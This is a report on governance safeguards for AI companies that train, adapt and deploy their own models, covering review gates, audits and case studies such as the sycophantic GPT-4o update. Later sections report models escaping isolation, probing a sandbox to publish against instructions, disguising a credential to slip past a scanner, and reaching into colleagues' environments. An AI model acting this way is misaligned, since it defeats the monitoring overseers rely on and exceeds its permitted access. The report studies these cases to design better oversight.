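# Governance safeguards for AI companies that develop, adapt and deploy their own models

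## What it means for one AI company to develop, adapt and deploy a model

A vertically integrated AI developer (an "integrated developer") trains an AI model, adapts it into products and runs those products for customers itself. OpenAI does this with the models behind ChatGPT, and Google does it with Gemini. Elsewhere in the industry, separate firms do this work, and each firm that receives a model from another has a reason to examine it closely. An integrated developer can release a model to the public without passing it to another firm, and so without that check. This report covers four of the safeguards that researchers, policy groups and some of the companies themselves have proposed to make up for this: separating the teams that build a model from those that judge it, bringing in an outside auditor when the model moves from one phase to the next, closer scrutiny by regulators, and publishing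 how the company governs itself.

### One model, from training to release

Development is the training of a general-purpose model until it is ready to use. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well across many kinds of task. Adaptation is any later change to the model or its surroundings to suit a particular purpose. Deployment means putting the model to use, either among the company's staff (internal deployment) or for outside users (external deployment).

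OpenAI's model Astra shows how much can happen before a company deploys a model. In August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that it might reach "Critical", a threshold for cyberattack capabilities in the company's own rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover security flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, and it needed no human direction along the way. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which obliged the company to put stronger safeguards in place.

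*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes the three stages its models now go through: research, internal deployment, and external deployment. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed summary. In the research stage, the model trains in an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and a central control can cut off its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust alignment, meaning the model's disposition to behave as its makers intend, to prevent harm by itself. The company had recent reason for caution, because in July a research model had escaped its isolated environment during a test and broken into the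 systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

OpenAI then makes the model available to its staff, moving it out of isolation and into, for example, the version of ChatGPT they use for ordinary work. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before the move, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, in part by replaying records of past work from its coding assistant, Codex. The model is therefore already deployed and doing real work inside the company before launch day.

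Internal deployment therefore involves much more than preparing for public release. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* identifies three features of it: lower safeguards than a public product would have, privileged access, and privileged application, meaning uses that outside customers do not get. Internal deployment can also reveal faults that testing missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work alone for long periods, which failed during limited staff use in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

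In this episode, adaptation came after deployment. OpenAI's three stages don't list adaptation separately, which is probably realistic, because the work goes on before and after every other step. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, lists the forms it takes. A company can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on narrower material. It can also leave the weights unchanged and instead change the model's standing instructions, the database it can consult, the tools it can use, or the filters on its inputs or outputs. OpenAI's Rosalind, a life-sciences model that the company offers only to vetted users, is an adapted product of this general sort. The effort an adaptation takes is a poor guide to its importance. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, points out that a firm can change a model's risks without spending much,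 for instance by removing its safety layers.

Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, and reviews the alarms triggered by staff use. It publishes the results in a "system card", and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. After release, it searches across accounts for signs of misuse. Updates go through the same sequence and can fail it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

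Each of these moves is a phase transition, which occurs when a model passes from one phase to another or when its access, user base or permissions expand materially. For example, a model that has already been on sale for a year goes through a phase transition when its owner lets it send email.

### A chain of firms, and a single firm

In Airbnb's customer support, several companies share this work instead of one doing it all. Alibaba, in China, trained the Qwen models and released them as "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Airbnb customised them. The customised models run on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to a House of Representatives investigation described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures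 of about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day for one model, and about 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls for another.

The coding platform Cursor is a less clear-cut case. Its developer, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on code. Customers saw only the name Composer 2. The Chinese base became public after an outside developer identified it, although Cursor's technical report does name it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the Select Committee on China, is concerned more generally that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

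Anthropic trains Claude, turns it into a coding agent called Claude Code, and sells that agent to the public. Google trains Gemini and has built it into search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Neither company needs another company to accept its model before shipping its own products.

Most of these companies also let outsiders build on their models, so integration comes in degrees. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2024) has separate checklists for closed deployment, where the developer puts the model straight into products, for restricted access, where outsiders use a model that stays under the provider's control, and for open release. Gemini in Gmail is an example of closed deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell restricted access while marketing applications of their own, and SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI, offers xAI's Grok to outside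 developers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites an estimate that application developers paid over $37 billion for such access in 2025, three times the figure for the year before. Meta went further towards open release in 2024, when it made its Llama 3 models available for download while running its own assistant on them.

SpaceX also bought Cursor in August 2026. SpaceX is therefore an integrated developer for Grok, but for Composer 2 it owns the company that adapted another developer's model. Because the label "integrated developer" applies better to individual models than to whole companies, anyone writing rules for integrated developers will have to specify which of a company's models they mean.

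### The checks that firms place on one another

A firm that takes a model from another firm can protect itself by contract, by testing the model, and by refusing the deal. The House investigation shows how uneven these protections are in practice.

A buyer can use a contract to set out what a model must do and who pays when it fails, but companies that download a model usually have no such contract. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Downloadable models do come with licences, which can impose real obligations. The Chinese commentator 王 (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, writes that Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue,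 to display the model's name prominently. He puts Cursor's revenue at the time at about $167 million a month. Such a term has little effect until someone notices which model a product uses, and in Cursor's case that person had no connection to Cursor or Kimi's developer.

Acceptance tests look more reliable when a company is evaluating someone else's model, because it can reject the model without embarrassment. DoorDash's engineers, for example, downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. But a buyer also knows less about the model than its developer does. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that firms building on another company's model depend on the developer's assurances about its behavior and limits, while the developer cannot foresee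 every risk of using it in a particular setting. The House committees add that the security properties of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

Customers can still switch models, and suppliers can refuse customers. DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic did so because of rivalry, and Ramzanali and Wheeler treat the decision as an abuse. Nothing guarantees that suppliers will refuse customers for safety reasons.

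Most of these safeguards disappear inside one company. The product division cannot sue the research division over a defective model. It can run an acceptance test, but the testers and the people who built the model answer to the same chief executive, who may also want to meet a launch date. The product division could in principle use a competitor's model instead. But Ramzanali and Wheeler, writing about SpaceX before the purchase, expected Cursor and xAI to have an incentive to favour each other once they shared an owner.

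An integrated developer that also sells access to its model faces more of a check than a fully closed one, because outside customers can test the model, complain and leave. But this check begins only at external deployment, so it doesn't cover a model that staff are already using on the company's source code before release. The loss of this check doesn't settle whether integrated developers are riskier overall, because a single company can also see the whole system, while each firm in a chain sees only its own part.

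### Rules a company sets for itself, and four safeguards

No second firm is involved when the model passes from one phase to the next, so the check at that point is whatever the company sets up. The basic check is a review gate, which keeps the model from moving to the next phase until a named person or body has approved the move on stated evidence. If no specific person or body has to approve the move, or the company hasn't decided beforehand what evidence they must see, the review does little to restrain it.

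Gates usually depend on a safety framework, a developer's published rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what must be in place before it proceeds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds recurring elements in different developers' frameworks, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some provision for oversight, though the details vary by company.

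A safety case is narrower because it covers one stated activity, such as a particular training run. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments, but AI companies mostly do not yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or reactors.

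A company can write all of this down and still be the one assessing its own work. The four safeguards address different ways that self-assessment can go wrong.

**Internal separation** means rules that keep those who build or sell a model from also judging whether it is safe to proceed. The rules guard against approval by people who want the model to go ahead. For staff use, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that one team assess the model and a separate board decide, with the team switching on access only after the board approves. OpenAI's framework is looser. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

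In a **third-party audit**, an outside body with access to non-public information examines a company's safety claims and practices. The audit is meant to catch mistaken or flattering safety claims that outsiders without that access could not. A related early practice is embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside the company during training and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four such groups in November 2026.

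**Closer regulatory scrutiny** involves a body that can compel the company to comply. Both safeguards above depend on the company's consent, and a company under commercial pressure can overrule its own reviewers or decline to hire an auditor. The advocacy group ARI's blueprint proposes that government set binding standards, examine developers itself, accredit private verifiers to help, and issue penalties.

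**Public disclosure of governance** means publishing who makes a company's decisions, and what rules and evidence they use. It is meant to prevent the company from making promises so vague that no one can tell whether it has broken them, or from quietly loosening its rules when they become inconvenient. One example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. Disclosure doesn't directly stop a company from doing anything, so it depends on customers, journalists, employees or regulators reading what the company publishes and being able to act on it.

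## Why one company doing all three may need extra safeguards, and the arguments against

The case for extra safeguards relies on five mechanisms, each with its own premises. Some of these mechanisms involve commercial pressure or secrecy in general, so they would apply to other AI companies too. A rule covering only companies that do all three would therefore miss part of the problem.

### How integration could make a developer less safe

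The simplest argument for extra safeguards is that a company deploying its own model has no outside buyer to test the model and turn it down. Such a buyer makes the public safer only if it can find dangerous faults, has a reason to look for them, and is able to reject the model. The companies in the House investigation could mostly switch models, sometimes after a delay, but it is more doubtful that they had a reason to look for dangerous faults. A food delivery company, for example, has a strong reason to check that its support chatbot doesn't insult people, but very little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone break into a bank. So integration probably removes a useful check on product faults and a weak one on the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

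Product revenue can also affect safety decisions. The people who approve a release may benefit from it within weeks, while any harm is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. Elon Musk testified in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. He said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that his own company, xAI, had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

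A dispute over computing power at OpenAI shows how the pressure might work. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to align far more capable models. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

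A board with formal power over management may struggle to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, interpret this as a conflict between OpenAI's mission and its commercial side, and propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. But none of this evidence is specific to integration. A developer that only sold access to other firms would also need revenue and computing power. An integrated company also has its own product launches, and the people judging the model may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

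An integrated developer also sees how users react to its product and can train the next version on those reactions. When separate companies develop the model and run the application, the one running the application may keep that information to itself. Training on user reactions can be harmful, depending on what they measure. Complaints about wrong answers are useful, but approval is less reliable because people may approve of answers that are bad for them, and a model rewarded enough for approval will produce more such answers.

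A separate problem is that outsiders can't see how a company uses its models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models in-house. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable at an AI company, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale, and each advance could help the leading company extend its lead. Some models might only ever be used inside the company that made them. The report acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether companies assess such models less carefully, and it is unsettled how far existing laws apply to them. Because this can happen at a company that sells nothing, a rule that applied only to companies with public products would miss it.

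Finally, one mistaken assumption can affect every phase. The same company decides how its model should behave, chooses what to reward in training, writes the tests and interprets the results. If nobody there has thought of a particular fault, training won't penalise it and the tests won't check for it. A second firm helps only if it brings different tests, because if it relies on the developer's assurances it will repeat the developer's mistakes. The remedy is to have testers who think differently from the people who built the model, even if they work for the same company.

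### Integration and the power to slow down

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes a broader argument about the whole industry, not just a single model. In its hypothetical supply chain, one company makes all the chips, another makes all the operating systems, a third collects all the training data, a fourth trains all the base models and a fifth does all the fine-tuning. Any of the five could slow the others down if it became alarmed about AI, because the others could not replace it. If one company did everything, there would be no race between rivals, but safety would depend entirely on whether that company was cautious.

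AI Impacts favours mergers or cooperation between competitors (horizontal integration) and opposes combining successive stages of production (vertical integration). It points out that antitrust law usually leans the other way, on the assumption that faster progress and lower prices are good. AI Impacts argues that faster progress could be bad if a technology might threaten human survival.

The argument is much weaker for the industry as it exists. It depends on each company in the chain being hard to replace, and DoorDash had plenty of developers to choose from. A supplier that refused to sell on safety grounds would probably lose the customer without slowing anyone down. Even in the imaginary industry it describes, AI Impacts doubts that any of the five could stop development completely. An integrated developer can also slow itself down, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But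 no supplier or buyer in the middle of the process could have made that decision if OpenAI had not.

### Why integration may make a developer safer

An integrated developer has more to lose when its model misbehaves than a separate developer or deployer would, and so has more reason to prevent failures. The same company loses the customers and has to defend itself in public or in court. When the developer and deployer are separate firms, the developer may hardly notice a failure. Airbnb, for example, has paid Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so Alibaba would lose no payments if Airbnb's support chatbot gave guests terrible advice.

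This argument holds only if the company itself suffers when its product causes harm. It usually does, and quickly, when the harm is to paying customers. It may not when the harm is to people who never used the product, unless a court or regulator intervenes. No company can compensate the public for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The argument is therefore strong for ordinary product failures but weak for rare, very large ones.

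An integrated developer also can't shift blame to another firm. If two firms contribute to a product, the developer can say that the deployer misused the model, and the deployer can say that the model was already faulty. Victims and regulators may need years to work out who is responsible. If one company develops, adapts and deploys the model, they can send complaints to that company and demand all the records from it.

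Perhaps the best argument for integration is that the company that trained a model has its earlier versions, its test results and the record of what went wrong when staff used it. When OpenAI's long-running model failed inside the company, staff turned the failures into new tests. A buyer would have had to discover those failures itself or rely on the seller to disclose them. If safeguards separate the people who judge a model from those who build it, the company could lose some of this knowledge.

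The company can also repair the model itself. A deployer that finds a fault in someone else's model can add a filter, change the instructions or train the model further, but it can't make the original developer correct the version everyone else uses. An integrated developer can withdraw a bad version from all its users at once, which nobody can do after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

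Another objection is that the rules should depend on risk, not corporate structure. A small company that trains and sells its own translation model is an integrated developer but may pose almost no danger. A firm that strips the safety features from another company's powerful open-weight model may be very dangerous without being integrated. Corporate structure is also hard to define. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Trade Commission study of AI partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, which found that they varied in ownership, revenue-sharing, control and exclusivity. If integration triggered expensive duties, companies could rearrange their contracts to stay outside the definition.

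This objection is strong against a rule that treats all integrated developers alike. It is weaker against a rule that uses a model's risk to decide whether it must be checked, and the company's structure to decide who must check it. At an integrated developer, the people who measure the risk work for the company whose launch depends on the result. A threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities offers little protection if the only people testing for them want the model to fall below it.

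### What an economic model says about integration

Xu and colleagues also built a two-period mathematical model of what happens when a developer and a deployer merge. In the first period, a developer sells access to its AI model, and a deployer adapts that model into an application. In the second, a rival developer offers another model and the deployer can switch.

The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a licence fee, w, on each unit. It chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adaptation. More effort makes a better application, which people use more, and the units are set so that use equals Q as well. Adaptation costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c scales the cost and η stands for openness, meaning how easy the developer has made it to inspect and modify its model. The deployer's profit in the first period is therefore

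(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η),

and it is highest when

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c.

The licence fee, w, works like a tax on the deployer's effort, because each improvement brings in more use and the developer takes a cut of the proceeds. Once the two firms merge, one part of the company no longer charges the other, so w disappears from the formula. The merged company also chooses maximum openness, because its product team can no longer take what it learns to a rival. In one of the paper's numerical examples, θ is 5, c is 1, the high licence fee is 2.5 and maximum openness is 1.5. If the separate developer charges the high fee and is fully open, the deployer's first-period effort is 3.125, half the merged company's 6.25.

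The drawback comes in the second period. In the main version of the model, the integrated company must keep using its own model, while a separate deployer may switch to the rival's. The rival's model may be cheaper to adapt, partly because information published about the first model helps with the second. However, using a model teaches the deployer how to adapt it more cheaply, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to the rival's model. The parameter k measures the strength of this learning. With no learning and a fee of 0.5 for the rival's model, the deployer that switches in the same example makes a second-period effort of about 14.1, while the integrated company's effort stays at 6.25.

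As k rises, the integrated company catches up, and in this example users do better under integration once k exceeds about 0.17. The model allows values up to about 0.27. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that integration raises the two firms' joint profit, the benefit to users and total welfare when learning is strong enough, but can lower all three when learning is weak. They also find that, when switching is profitable, letting a company use the rival's model for some of its operations leaves people better off than banning that model completely.

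The result supports part of the case for integration, since a merged company invests more in adapting its model at first, though the extra effort might go into either safety testing or making the application harder to stop using. It also supports part of the case against, since the company gives up the ability to walk away. But "welfare" here means the firms' profits plus the benefit to users. The economic analysis leaves out harm to anyone else, and no deployer in it rejects a model for being unsafe. It also holds the underlying model's capability fixed, so it can't describe a company whose next model is much more dangerous than its last.

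The model also assumes that people use an application exactly as much as is good for them, which would mean that an application people use more is always better for them. OpenAI nearly made the same assumption in April 2025.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how this happened.

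The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

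Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and they seemed to like it. No test used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

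Integration seems to have contributed in two ways. Because OpenAI ran ChatGPT as well as developing the model, it could feed users' reactions straight back into training. It then used another group of users' reactions to judge the result, so the test relied on the same mistaken assumption as the training. Integration made this mistake easier to make, but a separate developer could have bought similar feedback from a deployer and made it too. A separate deployer might also have welcomed a model that its customers preferred.

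OpenAI's repair of the model is good evidence against extra safeguards, because separate companies developing, adapting and deploying it would have struggled to act as quickly. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not working as it should, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Internal separation could have caught the problem if the testers had had the power to stop the launch. They had already noticed something, so OpenAI needed a rule about whose judgement prevailed more than it needed better information. An outside audit might have helped if it had covered the model's personality, but auditors checking whether the model would help with bioweapons or cyberattacks would have had little reason to examine that. OpenAI's own tests for blocking a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The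 company had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so a review reserved for major launches would have missed it. Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

### Grok's images on X

In early 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of people on the social network X. In April, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described the chatbot's tendency to create nonconsensual images of adults and explicit images of children. Axios did not report how xAI decided which requests Grok would accept, so the episode is better evidence of who was harmed than of how the company came to allow it.

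Musk's companies trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the network on which the images appeared. That is more integration than OpenAI has, but it wasn't necessary for the harm, because an independent app built on a downloadable image model could make the same sort of picture. Integration may, however, have made the network less likely to refuse the generator. A social network that licenses an image generator from another firm has its own reasons to reject one that undresses people, including pressure from advertisers and the law. X had those reasons too, but rejecting Grok would have meant rejecting another of its owner's products. An independent network might still have accepted the generator to gain traffic.

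The episode weakens the claim that an integrated developer bears the consequences of its own failures. Much of the harm fell on the people in the pictures, who may not have been customers of X or xAI and so may have had no subscription to cancel or contract to enforce. The company could fix the model at its source, but that ability helped only to the extent that the company was willing to use it.

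The company should have had a review gate before giving users of X access to the image tools, since that greatly expanded who could use them and where the results would appear. Finding the fault shouldn't have needed an expert, because a tester could have typed in the obvious requests. An audit would therefore have helped mainly by making the fault hard to ignore. If the company was willing to release the tools anyway, only a regulator with the power to restrict them could have protected people who had no dealings with the company.

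### GPT-4 in Bing, before the safety board approved it

Microsoft's use of GPT-4 is a helpful comparison because OpenAI developed the model and Microsoft put it into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board was to review models that reached certain levels of capability before their first release or their deployment in a product. Microsoft said that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

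But Microsoft had reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker's investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know what they were testing. OpenAI's board of directors didn't know about the test either. According to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she had heard about "the breach". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

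During the testing in India, months before Bing's chatbot became notorious for threatening and insulting its users, an early version told a user that he was "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said after the public launch that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair argument for limited trials with real users, but a poor defence of this one, because Microsoft went on to launch a chatbot that behaved in much the same way. Semafor noted that Microsoft hadn't initially revealed the Indian test or anything it might have learned there. OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft about launching the chatbot before it was ready (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*).

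Integration can't have caused this failure, since the developer and the deployer were separate companies. The episode also undermines the idea that a buyer will be the cautious party, because here the buyer was in a hurry and the supplier had doubts. The two firms also weren't at arm's length. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had been taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. A buyer in that position can't easily end the relationship, and a supplier may hesitate to confront such a large partner.

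A single company might not have done better, since testimony about OpenAI suggests that people can try to get around an internal board too. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no". She was testifying in Musk's lawsuit. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the case was about the company's charitable mission, not its safety reviews.

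On paper, the joint board already separated the decision from the people who wanted to launch. But it had no way to keep the model from users until it had approved the test. An auditor could have found the breach by comparing the board's approvals with the places where GPT-4 was running. This would have required access to both companies' records but not much AI expertise. The auditor would also have needed to report directly to OpenAI's directors, because the executive who briefed them had left the test out.

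## Listing the phase transitions and deciding which ones need a review

Microsoft reportedly went ahead with a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board it had set up with OpenAI, so the board had no chance to stop it. To avoid this, a company has to identify all of its phase transitions before deciding which to review. It then decides what triggers a review, who makes the decision, what evidence they must see, and under what conditions an approval is reversed.

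### Making the list

Most transitions fit into six types.

| Transition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start of staff use | The model leaves isolation and does ordinary work in the company | OpenAI adding a model to its staff's version of ChatGPT |
| Wider permissions | The model can reach or do something new | An assistant gaining the ability to send email |
| Product fine-tuning or other adaptation | The company changes the model or its surroundings for a purpose | OpenAI's life-sciences model, Rosalind |
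| Limited release | A restricted group of outsiders gets access | Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India |
| General release | The public gets access | The launch of Bing's chatbot |
| Material update | A model already in use changes enough to affect its risks | The sycophantic GPT-4o update |

Some changes belong to more than one type. For example, putting Grok's image tools on X brought the model both a new audience and a new publishing channel. The company can record such a change once and follow the strictest rule that applies to it.

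The best source for the list is probably the company's records of where each model runs and what it can access. A calendar of product launches would leave out trials, such as the Indian test.

The list will be long. Between 7 October and 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Safety* news page an update to two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, an addendum to Astra's system card covering GPT-6.1 Terra, and a new cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. Those are only the changes OpenAI made public. A company that required a full review of each change would slow down a great deal or, more likely, start approving changes without much thought.

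### The gates OpenAI already has

OpenAI's November 2026 scheme puts a safety review at two of these points, when internal deployment starts and when external deployment starts. 日本時事新聞 explains that the main protection changes at the start of internal deployment from isolation to the model's alignment, backed by monitoring and classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests).

A review has to test the protections the company will rely on in the next phase, because even good evidence that a model never escaped from isolation does little to predict how it will behave with access to the company's source code.

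The two gates don't cover some transitions. A model can stay in internal deployment for months while its permissions expand from reading documents to changing servers. A company that copied only OpenAI's three stages would need separate rules for permissions and adaptations.

Training may also need a gate. A training run isn't a phase transition, because the model stays in development throughout, but the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still a research model. OpenAI argues for strict controls at this stage because research models haven't finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one, and experiments can be larger than anything the company sells. In one experiment, OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

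In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that would add this earlier gate. They call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a highly capable model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the requirement also covers starting a run, and that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

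### Why staff use needs its own gate

OpenAI's tests had missed failures that appeared when staff used one of its models. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In July 2026, OpenAI described how the model behaved when it met obstacles.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and published the result.

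In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting a login credential in its code, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's controls mostly judged one step at a time.

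This episode may not be a good argument for a gate before staff use. OpenAI tested the model first and the tests missed these failures, so a gate that relied on the same tests would have let the model through.

A gate can also grant limited approval, allowing a few people to use the model under close monitoring and requiring another approval before anyone else gets access. OpenAI says that limited, monitored use let it find the problems and suspend access. If it had given the model to all its staff at once, the same failures could have been much harder to contain.

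The contest entry also shows that internal use can affect people outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm because the entry contained a better way to train a small model. If the model had published customer data or a working cyberattack, withdrawing the material would have come too late. A company that waits until public release to review a model accepts this risk during internal use, even if nobody decided to.

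OpenAI effectively used a second gate before restoring access. It replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved with the new safeguards running, and they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. An outside reviewer might have rated these as more serious, which is a good reason to have someone else check the ratings. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

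*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends going further before staff use begins, by testing for "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend) and writing a system card for the internal launch. It also finds a precedent in other dangerous fields, such as work with biological agents and toxins, where rules limit who inside an organisation may use something. In both July examples, the model was fairly open about what it was doing. A scheming model would be harder to catch through monitoring, so testing beforehand would matter more.

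### Choosing the triggers

A capability trigger requires a review when there is evidence that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds work this way. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and it extended its monitoring from Astra's training and evaluations to all use of the model with tools. It did this more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. That seems right, since a company that waits for certainty may be using a dangerous model in the meantime.

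Capability triggers miss harm that needs no new capability, as when GPT-4o became more flattering without becoming better at anything dangerous. These triggers also depend on somebody running the right test at the right time, and on agreement about where the threshold lies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which all developers would have to show adequate safeguards at successive thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but leaves the exact threshold open.

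A company can also require a review after a set amount of change, whatever the tests show. An early version of OpenAI's framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time "effective training compute" doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. With this rule, a company knows in advance when the next test is due and can't skip it because the model seems harmless.

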